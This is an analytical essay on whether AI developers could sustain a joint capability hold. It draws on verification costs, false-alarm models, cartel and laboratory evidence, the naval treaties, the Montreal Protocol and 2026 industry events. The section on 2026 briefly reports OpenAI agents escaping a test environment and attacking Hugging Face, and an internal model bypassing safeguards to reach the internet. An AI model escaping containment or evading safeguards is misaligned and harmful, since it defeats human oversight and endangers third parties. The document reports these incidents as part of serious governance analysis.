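The version with a mutual auditor comes closest to a single inspector. One organisation tests the models of all the participating developers and tells all of them if any model fails. Its contract with each developer allows it to share these failures. The auditor could also have the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. It needs one contract per developer, so twenty developers need twenty contracts. Sharing results through a third party may also avoid some of the antitrust trouble that competitors risk when they agree among themselves to hold back products.

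In the fourth version, the law requires the tests and the pause, and a regulator enforces both. This costs about the same per developer, but it also covers companies that would never have signed.

A strong objection to the mutual auditor is that auditing is profitable, so other firms would enter the business unless the law prevented them. A developer could then choose the most lenient auditor that still looked respectable, and auditors would compete for clients by being lenient. An auditor that told a client to stop a product could also expect to be sued for the lost profit.

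Using several auditors instead of one would add little to the cost of monitoring. If four auditors shared twenty developers, the six pairs of auditors would raise the number of relationships from 20 to 26. The larger problem would be uneven standards, because a hold would be only as strict as its most lenient auditor. If a regulator assigned auditors or drew them by lot, they would have no incentive to attract developers by being lenient, and the market would not have to be limited to one firm.

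So far, evaluators at the two leading companies have divided the work mostly by subject. SecureBio reviews Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, and Transluce reviews OpenAI's alignment tests. Because these evaluators cover different subjects, a company can't choose the more lenient one. But somebody has to combine their partial findings into one judgement about compliance, and nobody in either programme has that job.

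### Four kinds of cost

Inspectors' salaries are only part of the bill, and the other parts grow for different reasons.

- **Fixed costs** come from agreeing on definitions and building tools. Members have to define the ceiling, choose the tests and develop the monitoring equipment whether there are two of them or twenty.
- **Costs per developer** include evaluators, secure computers and lawyers for each company.
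- **Costs per site** come from inspecting data centres. A company may own several, or rent space in one that belongs to somebody else.
- **Search costs** come from looking for training that nobody has declared. They depend on the territory and the computing capacity to be covered, and hardly at all on how many developers have signed up.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that if one fails, the others still work. One layer uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The costs differ by type. Built-in features need a large research effort and the cooperation of a few chip makers, after which every new chip includes them. Attached devices need equipment and access at each site. Programmes for staff need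 legal protection and a trusted contact in each organisation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often stand in for them. This replaces a fixed cost with one that recurs at every site. Each additional developer would therefore add more to the cost of a hold that started in 2027 than to the cost of one that started after a decade of research on chips.

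As an invented example, suppose that definitions and tools cost $60 million a year and the search for undeclared training costs $40 million. Each developer adds $4 million for staff and $3 million for inspecting three data centres. The total is $114 million for two developers, $135 million for five and $240 million for twenty. Going from two developers to twenty roughly doubles the total, and the cost per developer falls from $57 million to $12 million.

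The need for faster checks could change this. The six-layer study estimates that making a check *X* times more timely typically costs about *X* times as much. Scaling the costs per developer and per site to the delays that the market model tolerates, with five developers as the baseline, gives totals of about $105 million, $135 million and $710 million. The variable part of the cost then grows roughly with the square of the number of developers, even with only one inspector.

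The lower totals apply if cheating multiplies every developer's profit by the same factor, because the tolerable delay then doesn't depend on the number of developers.

Twenty developers with the same total stock of chips as five have no more computing power to inspect, but when several companies rent from one cloud provider, the inspector has to work out which training run belongs to which company. The search for undeclared training also gets more expensive each year, even if the membership never changes, because smaller clusters become able to reach the ceiling and inspectors have to cover them too.

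### What nuclear inspections have cost

The longest record of one body inspecting many parties comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. The number of states with IAEA safeguards in force rose from roughly 175 in 2010 to roughly 189 in 2023. Over the same period, the number of facilities and other locations under safeguards grew from about 1,200 to more than 1,300, and the stock of nuclear material grew by about a third. In most of those years, inspectors spent between 12,000 and 14,000 days in the field.

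The regular safeguards budget rose from about €120 million to about €150 million a year, but euro-area prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the budget hardly grew in real terms. These figures exclude member states' voluntary contributions. The agency covered fourteen more states and a third more material with almost no real increase in its regular budget, partly because it used more remote monitoring and concentrated its visits where the risk was higher.

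Dividing the 2023 budget by the number of states gives about €0.8 million each, but few states are close to that average. About a hundred have little or no nuclear material and receive few inspections. By contrast, the agency's director general said after the 2015 nuclear deal that inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in Iran, more than a fifth of the worldwide total. The cost of adding a party thus depends on how many facilities it has and how much the others distrust it.

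AI developers resemble the states that are expensive to inspect, because every independent developer can, by definition, train a model near the frontier. None is like a state without nuclear material. Going from five developers to twenty would probably add more cost per developer than the IAEA's last fourteen states added per state. Inspections might still be cheaper for organisations that become able to reach the ceiling late in a long hold, if inspectors could treat them as the IAEA treats states with small quantities of nuclear material.

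Even an expensive inspectorate would cost little compared with what the industry spends. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day. The annual safeguards budget would cover less than two days of that spending. Staffing, secrecy and consent are more likely than money to be the obstacles to inspecting twenty developers.

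### False alarms

Suppose that inspectors wrongly accuse each developer with a probability of 1% a month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 21% with two developers, 45% with five and 91% with twenty. Even if all twenty developers keep the hold, the first false accusation comes after about five and a half months on average.

Mutual inspection makes false alarms more likely. If every developer inspects every other, and each inspection has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, the monthly risk of at least one false alarm is 18% with five developers and 98% with twenty. The true figures are lower because inspectors looking at the same company would often make the same mistake, but each extra inspector would still add some suspicion. A single inspector who checks more often has the same problem to a lesser degree.

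The effect of a false alarm depends on the response to it. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this for cartels in 1984. In their model, firms cannot see each other's sales. They see only the market price, which falls when a member cheats but also when demand is weak. The firms keep their output low until the price drops below a trigger level, then compete fully for a fixed number of periods before cooperating again.

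If the trigger and length of price wars are set correctly, no firm cheats. Price wars still break out, because demand is sometimes weak. Firms have to fight them even though they know no one cheated, because otherwise a firm could cheat and blame the market.

The same reasoning applies to a hold in which any alarm sends everyone back to racing for a while. This example uses the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above, in which a developer gets 3 a month under the hold, 2 while everyone races, and 4 in a month when it alone cheats. The discount factor is 0.99 a month, and a real breach has a 50% chance of raising an alarm in the month it occurs. The table shows the shortest period of racing that deters cheating, and the share of time the hold is in force when nobody cheats.

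| | Two developers | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm in a month | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| Average time until one occurs | 50 months | 20 months | 5.5 months |
| Shortest racing spell that deters cheating | 3 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| Share of time the hold is in force | 94% | 87% | 52% |

The spell of racing after an alarm has to be longer with twenty developers because the threat of a race deters each of them less. A developer that cheats risks triggering a race that a false alarm about one of the others would probably have triggered soon anyway. If racing after an alarm lasted forever, the expected loss from a month's cheating would be about sixteen times the gain with two developers, eight times with five and twice with twenty. With twenty, cheating would roughly break even if inspectors caught a real breach a quarter of the time instead of half.

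Each false alarm permanently raises the capability ceiling, because developers cannot undo the capability they gain while racing, whereas a cartel can raise its prices again after a price war. Over two years, false alarms would lead twenty honest developers to spend about eleven months racing, five to spend about three months, and two to spend about six weeks. With twenty developers, the arrangement would be closer to slowing development by half than to holding it.

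*Coordinated Pausing* avoids this danger because when one developer's model fails its tests, the other developers pause too. A mistaken failure therefore causes an unnecessary stop but adds no risk. Twenty developers, each with a 1% monthly error rate, would still face such a stop about every five and a half months, and some would be tempted to leave. For this reason, *Coordinated Pausing* recommends a high threshold for triggering a pause, but notes that the threshold must still catch dangerous models.

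A hold with penalties for breaches can get most of the same protection if the response to a suspected breach comes in steps. When the IAEA finds a discrepancy, for example, it asks the state to explain and may ask for further access. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the IAEA takes it to its governing board, which can refer it to the United Nations Security Council.

If a follow-up inspection, completed within the month, clears nine in ten false alarms, the chance of a false finding falls to 0.1% per developer per month. The chance of at least one in a year is then 2% for two developers, 6% for five and 21% for twenty, so twenty developers with a follow-up are about as safe from a mistaken breakdown as two without one. Even if the follow-up also wrongly clears a tenth of real breaches, a three-month racing spell is enough to deter twenty developers, and the hold is in force about 94% of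 the time.

Twenty honest developers would together face only about two and a half follow-up inspections a year. But follow-ups take time, and larger groups can tolerate less delay. If twenty developers can tolerate five months before they react to a cheat, a three-month follow-up uses up more than half of that time, while the same delay would hardly matter to two developers. An inspector would want the right to demand a temporary stop to the suspect training run during the follow-up, so that a cheat gains nothing from the delay.

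Penalizing only the accused developer would also limit the damage from false alarms, because a wrong finding would hurt one company instead of ending the agreement. But the inspector would then have to identify the offender, which the firms in Green and Porter's model could not do because they saw only a falling price. Members may also refuse to let inspectors in unless they believe a mistaken penalty can be reversed.

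## What do experiments, cartels and treaties show about group size?

The models so far rest on assumed payoffs, and they differ on how much harder an agreement gets as members join. Laboratory games, price-fixing cartels and treaties offer evidence of how people behave in practice. Much of the debate about group size goes back to a 1973 theoretical paper that put the boundary between a small group and a large one at five.

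### Selten's dividing line

Selten's *A simple model of imperfect competition* (1973) studies identical sellers who can agree to limit their output. Each seller first decides whether to join the talks, without knowing what the others will do. Those who join can then set quotas, which take effect only if every seller they cover proposes the same ones. Finally, all the sellers choose how much to produce. Nobody can break a quota, so a seller can escape the restraint only by staying out of the talks.

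If all *n* sellers join the cartel, together they earn the profit of a monopoly, and each gets 1/*n* of it. If one stays out, the others still cut their joint output to the monopoly level. The outsider does best by producing half as much as the others combined, which halves the profit on each unit sold. It then earns a quarter of the monopoly profit, however many sellers are in the cartel. Joining is at least as profitable as staying out when there are four sellers or fewer, so a cartel of all sellers breaks down when there are five or more.

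| Sellers | Each one's share of the monopoly profit if all join | What one seller gets by staying out | Chance that a cartel forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 22% |
| 6 | 17% | 25% | 1% |
| 20 | 5% | 25% | under 0.01% |

In Selten's solution, when there are five or more sellers, each joins the cartel only some of the time. With five sellers, each joins with a probability of 53%, and a useful cartel needs at least four members. A cartel of exactly four would give its members slightly more than this random joining does, but the fifth seller would earn twice as much as any of them, so no seller has a reason to accept being one of the four.

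Smaller cartels can still be stable in the model if the sellers settle who stays out. With five sellers, a cartel of four cuts total output by 10%. With twenty, the stable cartel has eleven members, and by Selten's formulas it cuts total output by about 0.25%, because the nine outsiders make up for almost all of the members' cuts.

Selten assumed perfect enforcement, so better monitoring would not help his sellers. It might not help a hold either if developers that stay out win the customers that members leave behind. But a developer that stays out and passes the ceiling also raises its own risk of catastrophe. If the expected loss from that added risk equals 10% of the monopoly profit, the largest group in which everyone joins rises from four to six. At 20%, it rises to twenty. Selten expected the dividing line to move with costs and demand. His model also lets every seller refuse to negotiate,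 which companies under a binding national law cannot do.

### Laboratory markets

In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) tested how the number of sellers affects behaviour. Participants played sellers in groups of two, three, four or five. They chose their output repeatedly in the same group and could not talk. Some pairs held output down to keep the price up. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for sellers who each maximise their own profit. Groups of four and five never colluded, and some produced so much that the price fell almost to cost.

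This is the usual source for the claim that cooperation fails in groups of four. It applies to groups that must cooperate without communicating, whereas AI developers can talk to each other.

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, measured how much talking helps sellers collude. In their study, 168 students played sellers in groups of two, four, six or eight, with six groups of each size in the main experiment. Each seller set a price from 0 to 100 and had no costs. All the buyers went to the cheapest seller, so the lowest price set the market price, much as the least restrained developer determines how far capability rises under a hold. Each phase of the game lasted at least 20 rounds, after which every round had a one-in-six chance of being the last. In the second phase, the sellers could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round.

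| Sellers | Average price without talk | Average price with talk | Average run of rounds with everyone at 100, with talk | Chance of returning to 100 in the next round after the price falls below 99, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 94 | 10.8 | 19% |
| 4 | 6 | 81 | 16.0 | 9% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65 | 4.3 | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 55 | 3.6 | 1% |

Talking raised the price in all 24 groups. The increase was largest in groups of four, at 75 points, because pairs already did fairly well without talking and larger groups found it hard to keep their promises. When sellers could talk, the price fell gradually from groups of two to groups of eight, and only the difference between two and eight was statistically significant in a direct comparison.

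The last column may matter more for a hold than the prices do. Larger groups broke down more often and were much less likely to repair the agreement afterwards. Once the price had fallen, a pair had about a one-in-five chance of restoring it in the next round, compared with about one in a hundred for a group of eight.

The 1 − 1/*n* condition predicts these results badly. If we treat the five-in-six chance of another round as the discount factor, it predicts that groups of two, four and six could sustain the top price and groups of eight could not. But groups of four and six got almost nothing without talking, while groups of eight that talked got more than half the maximum, although they had no reason to cooperate under the theory. The condition shows when cooperation is possible, but people also have to coordinate on it, and talking seems to help.

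Talking also had a lasting effect. Fonseca and Normann let six more groups of four exchange messages in the first phase but not the second. These groups' prices averaged 67 in the silent phase, compared with 6 for groups that had not yet talked. Prices in groups of four that never talked stayed below 6 in both phases, so experience alone does not explain the difference.

These results probably overstate how well eight AI developers would cooperate. The students saw every price at the end of each round, so they detected cheating at once, and a broken agreement cost them only a few pounds. Developers would have to detect hidden training runs. But the students could only type messages for a minute, and they had no contracts, inspectors or courts. The experiment therefore tests only the effect of talking, which brought groups of four most of the way to full cooperation but left groups of eight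 far short.

Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined the earlier literature with two new experiments on 368 participants. They found that tacit collusion falls from two sellers to three and again from three to four, whether sellers set prices or quantities.

The difference between three and four sellers is evidently small. Horstmann, one of the same researchers, had earlier concluded in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (2016) that markets with three and four sellers were equally competitive. In another experiment in that thesis, adding a third seller to a market of two lowered collusion by 10 to 22 points, depending on the measure, on a scale where 0 is the competitive prediction and 100 is full collusion. Letting sellers change their choices at any moment instead of in rounds lowered it by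 4 to 20 points. The timing of moves thus mattered about as much as a third competitor, which is a reason not to apply exact laboratory figures elsewhere.

Some of the effect comes from each seller's shrinking share rather than from the number of sellers itself. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that the number of firms has no direct effect on collusion when incentives are held constant. Martinez Martinez and Normann raise the possibility that cooperation also becomes riskier with more players, even where it remains an equilibrium, as in the pacing model.

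### Why larger groups can cooperate just as well

Public-goods experiments seem to contradict the market experiments. Participants receive tokens, which they can keep or put into a common fund that pays every member of the group. In 1994, Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams reported results for groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people. When each token in the fund paid every member 0.3 times the value of a kept token, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed more of their tokens than the smaller groups. When it paid 0.75 times that value, group size made no clear difference.

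The design explains much of the contrast. A member who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.3, a loss of 0.7 in a group of any size. The group as a whole receives 1.2 if it has four members and 30 if it has a hundred. Larger groups therefore have much more to gain from cooperating, while the temptation to keep the token is the same. If the fund instead paid a fixed total of 1.2 per token, split equally, each member's return would fall from 0.3 in a group of four to 0.06 in a group of twenty, and the loss from contributing would rise from 0.7 to 0.94.

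Safety from a catastrophe is closer to the first design, since one developer's protection does not reduce another's. This supports the earlier argument that the temptation to cheat need not keep growing with the number of developers. But a hold fails if only half the developers comply, whereas the fund adds up contributions, so a group still does fairly well when half its members give everything and half give nothing.

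John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment in 1990 that resembles a hold more closely. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7, and everybody's payoff depended on the lowest number in the group. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if all chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Nobody could gain by undercutting the others, so the only reason to choose a low number was the fear that somebody else would.

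Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played this game for ten rounds. In every group, the lowest choice fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. Most pairs that stayed together reached 7.

Group size matters so much here because each player must be surer of every other player as the group grows. For a player who considers only 1 and 7, choosing 7 instead of 1 gains $0.60 if everyone else chooses 7 and loses $0.60 if anyone chooses 1. Choosing 7 is therefore worthwhile if the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. A player in a pair must be more than 50% sure of the partner, while a player in a group of fifteen whose members decide independently must be about 95% sure of each of the other fourteen. The same rule would require 84% confidence in each of four rivals and 96% in each of nineteen.

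This is the clearest evidence that a group can fail because of its size even when no member wants to cheat. The players could not talk, however, and communication helps in this game too. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann later found that groups of nine coordinated much better when they could send each other free messages before choosing.

How a group reaches its size may also matter. Roberto Weber reported in 2006 that groups of twelve that started at full size fell to the lowest choice. Some groups that started as pairs and grew slowly kept making much higher choices, provided that newcomers had seen how earlier members behaved. This result is encouraging for a hold that starts with a few developers, since it would probably have to admit more members as other organisations came within reach of the ceiling. But Weber's newcomers had no reason to want the group to fail, whereas a late entrant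 in AI might join only to gain time.

### Cartels outside the laboratory

Cartels have formed in real markets with many sellers, although large laboratory groups that could not communicate failed to sustain collusion. Sonntag and Zizzo (2014), in *Institutional Authority and Collusion*, call this the "collusion puzzle" and attribute it to people in companies deferring to their superiors. In their experiment, firms colluded more when they left production decisions to middle managers and nudged them informally, whether there were two firms or four. Staff deference could likewise help a chief executive keep a hold or break it.

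Evidence on the membership of real cartels comes mostly from prosecutions. Arthur Fraas and Douglas Greer examined 606 American price-fixing cases from 1910 to 1972 and found that the median conspiracy had eight members and the most common number was four. The best-known survey of cartel studies, by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow (2006), concludes that there is "no simple relationship" between how concentrated an industry is and how likely it is to collude (quoted in Fonseca and Normann).

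In that survey, the average cartel lasted about five years, but many broke up within a year and others lasted more than a decade. Cheating was common, but cartels more often ended because new firms entered the market or because members could not agree on how to adjust the deal when demand or costs changed.

Large cartels often relied on trade associations, which gave members a reason to meet and a way to collect sales figures. The Sugar Institute, which David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied using notes from its meetings, brought together fourteen American sugar refiners from 1927 until the Supreme Court ruled against its practices in 1936. It standardised the terms of sale so that a secret discount would stand out, but did not fix prices directly. Members used the meetings to settle whether a suspicious sale broke the rules. Some cheated, but the others usually retaliated in a limited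 way and kept the agreement.

The lysine cartel of the 1990s had five main members, which sold an additive for animal feed. Each reported its monthly sales to one of the others, and a member that sold more than its share was supposed to buy from those that had sold less. The cartel lasted about three years and ended after an executive at one member began recording meetings for the FBI.

Both groups sent information to one place and had a way to correct small breaches without a price war. In a later study of 81 convicted international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with a plan for compensating members were less likely to break up, while cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to break up. This may be partly because cartels already in trouble were more likely to retaliate. Still, the finding is evidence against a hold whose only sanction is a return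 to racing.

Known cartels are a biased sample. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated in 1991 that the authorities caught at most 13% to 17% of price-fixing conspiracies in any year. At 15% a year, they would catch 15% of cartels that last one year, 56% of those that last five and 80% of those that last ten. The sample therefore contains too many long-lived cartels, and the true average life is probably shorter than five years. Larger groups may also be easier to catch because more people know the secret, which would make cartels look bigger than they usually are.

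Fonseca and Normann's results suggest another bias in court records. Two sellers who can keep prices high without talking have little reason to risk an illegal meeting. If cartels in their experiment had faced an expected fine of half the maximum price, groups of four would have formed them most often, and pairs less often. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) makes the same point with groups of two, four and six sellers who chose how much to produce. Court records could therefore show many medium-sized cartels even if smaller groups find it easier to cooperate.

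The evidence on how the agreements ended applies best to AI. New firms entering a market correspond to outside developers reaching the capability ceiling, and quarrels over adjusting the agreement correspond to quarrels over when to raise the ceiling. Both problems become more likely with more parties, and they would threaten a hold even if no member cheated. A legal hold would be easier to run than a cartel because its members could meet openly, hire an inspector and go to court.

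A cartel, however, raises its members' profits from the first day, while a hold requires developers to give up products they expect to sell, though it may save them money on training. The cartels lasted because their members profited from them, so their survival is weak evidence that developers would accept restraint for as long.

### The naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five countries. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five also agreed not to start any new battleships for ten years. Of the cases here, the treaty comes closest to a capability hold, because it capped the size of individual ships as well as total tonnage.

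The treaty had no inspectors. It could work without them because a battleship took about three years to build, in a dockyard that foreign observers could watch, and parliaments voted on the money in public. Some members did cheat on the weight of their ships, which outsiders could check far less easily than the number. Japan and Italy built cruisers that exceeded the limit of 10,000 tons per ship by a tenth or more. An inspector who can see a developer's data centres but cannot measure its models would have the same difficulty.

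The larger problem was that the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. Britain, the United States and Japan tried to close the gap at Geneva in 1927 without France and Italy, but even these three could not agree, because they wanted different kinds of ship. Under a hold, developers might similarly put their effort into whatever the ceiling does not cover, such as running many more copies of permitted models.

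All five powers signed the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which extended the pause in battleship building until the end of 1936. Only Britain, the United States and Japan accepted its limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Italy wanted equality with France, and France refused.

The smaller group had to allow for the countries outside it, so an "escalator" clause let any of the three exceed its limits if another country's shipbuilding threatened its security. Germany, which had not signed the Washington treaty, began a new type of heavily armed ship in 1929. France responded with a fast battleship in 1932, and Italy started two battleships in 1934. Both reactions were legal because France and Italy had tonnage to spare. A hold among the leading AI developers would need a similar clause, and every use of it would weaken the hold.

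Japan's withdrawal ended the naval treaty system. Many Japanese naval officers resented a treaty that allowed them three ships for every five allowed to Britain or America. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, in November 1930, months after his government had accepted the London limits. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, governments in Tokyo became less willing to accept foreign limits. Japan gave the required two years' notice at the end of 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

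The number of parties does not easily explain why the battleship limits collapsed. They held among five powers for more than a decade, partly because building up to them was expensive during the Depression. Japan, the power that left, belonged to both the smaller group and the larger one. A treaty between Britain and the United States alone might have survived, but it would have been of little use to either while Japan built freely.

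The number of members did affect what they could agree on. Five members could accept limits on battleships, but a quarrel between France and Italy kept both out of the wider limits, though neither had one of the largest navies. More members means more pairs that can quarrel over their relative standing, and one such quarrel was enough to split the treaty.

A common ceiling would avoid Japan's grievance, because every developer could rise to the same level. But the leaders would lose their advantage as the others caught up, and their departure would do the most damage. Japan's two-year notice gave its rivals time to respond because ships took longer than that to build. A developer could prepare in secret and train a model above the ceiling within months, so a notice period would help only if inspections continued throughout it.

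### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it at first, and nearly two hundred parties have since joined. It has worked despite its size, so the number of parties alone does not decide whether an agreement works.

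The number of producers mattered more. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and one of them, DuPont in the United States, made about a quarter. The treaty reflected this concentration. It could take effect once eleven states had ratified it, provided they accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption. A hold could use a similar rule and start once its members controlled, say, two-thirds of the computing power suitable for frontier training, however many there were.

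DuPont and its competitors were also developing substitutes for CFCs that would sell for more. A ban that applied to everyone protected the companies that had invested in these substitutes from rivals still selling cheaper CFCs. DuPont at first resisted tight controls, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. AI developers have no comparable replacement for a more capable model. Customers might pay extra for a model that is proven safe, but the leading companies already compete to sell the most capable one.

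Trade rules gave countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later rules restricted exports to them. Barrett argues that these restrictions reversed the incentive to leave that he had found in his basic model. The loss from staying out grows with each country that joins, and beyond a certain membership all the remaining countries prefer to join. Additional parties then strengthen the treaty, contrary to the usual claim that larger numbers make cooperation harder.

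Developers depend on advanced chips, which come from very few suppliers, so a hold could use access to chips in the same way. Membership would become more attractive as the countries that control the chip supply joined. But withholding chips works slowly against developers who already have large stocks, and a country that can make its own chips would be hard to exclude.

Richer members also solved part of the problem with money. From 1991, they paid the extra costs of developing countries, which had ten more years to comply. When Russia admitted in the mid-1990s that it could not meet its deadline, the other parties did not respond by resuming production. They pressed Russia to comply and helped it do so, with donors paying to close its CFC plants by the end of 2000.

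Monitoring was unusually cheap because CFCs mix through the atmosphere, so a few stations can measure them for the whole world. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. A study the next year traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. The stations cost the same however many countries belong to the treaty, but they took about six years to expose the breach. Breaches of a capability hold would have to be found sooner, and there is no equivalent of the atmosphere that collects evidence of hidden training runs.

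The breach came from outside the small group that had made the treaty workable. The big producers had left the business by then, and investigators found small factories in China illegally making insulating foam with CFC-11, an old chemical that was cheap and easy to make. Reaching a capability ceiling also gets cheaper over time, so the enforcers of a hold that began with a handful of well-known companies could eventually have to find similarly small violators who never took part in the negotiations.

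## What happened in 2026 when AI developers tried to slow down together?

Between June and December 2026, the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development. Some restricted their own companies, but no two companies announced a joint limit on speed or capability.

### A conditional offer and an open letter

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. In the essay, Anthropic said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

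A joint pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop on the same terms, and each to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thought that pausing alone would only change who was in front and might let the least careful developers catch up.

The offer was not binding. Anthropic was predicting its own behaviour, and it did not specify which developers count as near the frontier. The four highest-scoring companies in the October table are all American, so a pause across countries would have needed at least one lower-scoring developer.

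In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, had asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Amodei thinks instead that a pause made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. If other leaders agreed with him then, few would have joined even an agreement they fully trusted.

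In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down. Of the first twenty signatories listed, eight work at Anthropic, four at Google, four at OpenAI or its foundation, three at Meta and one at Thinking Machines. Amodei is the only chief executive among those twenty.

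John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. In a stag hunt, such shared expectations can determine whether the players cooperate. But the signatories were individuals, most of whom cannot decide what their companies train.

### The September essay

Amodei's essay of 12 September set out three steps, each involving more parties than the one before. First, a company could admit embedded evaluators on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

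He gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that the joint limits restrict training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. He added that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.

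Altman and Musk, who owns xAI, quickly agreed with the Anthropic chief's call for a slowdown, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman promised to admit evaluators as well, while Musk and Hassabis backed the general direction. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was less supportive. A few days later he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns.

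The two governments that matter most did not want a slowdown. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The article is not a formal refusal, but the proposal did give Beijing grounds for suspicion. Amodei wanted to coordinate with China while keeping American controls on chip exports, and he argued that the United States could pace AI development without losing its lead. The two governments did agree in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

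### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. These companies include all five American developers in the October table, as well as Nvidia, which makes chips.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the accord. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of all of this. The companies also agree to meet and develop common standards. According to the accord, turning these steps into law "may make sense" later.

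According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. It provides for no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both honour it while holding themselves to very different standards. It also sets no limit on speed, as Gan noted.

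Zuckerberg, who had doubted the need for a slowdown two weeks earlier, called the accord a significant positive step. His change of tone is easy to explain, since the accord called for audits but did not limit the pace of development.

Companies still slowed down or sped up for their own reasons. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Its rivals had no obligation to wait. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. By late November, OpenAI had released two new models and Google had released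 Gemini Neon, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei turned from voluntary coordination to law. He argued that compliance should be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single noncompliant company could endanger the public. This is the weakest-link argument applied to companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his proposed law would require only frontier companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. It would also let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use.

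Two of Amodei's proposals would limit the speed of AI development. Under the first, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build the next one. The wait would not apply to safety work, and an agency could extend it. The second is close to a capability hold. An agency would set capability thresholds, and developers could not train or deploy models beyond them without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to limits on computing power, but he names no thresholds.

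Anthropic's own measures are smaller. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving its successors. It has also delayed the start of its next pre-training run from November to January and transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic remains free to drop them.

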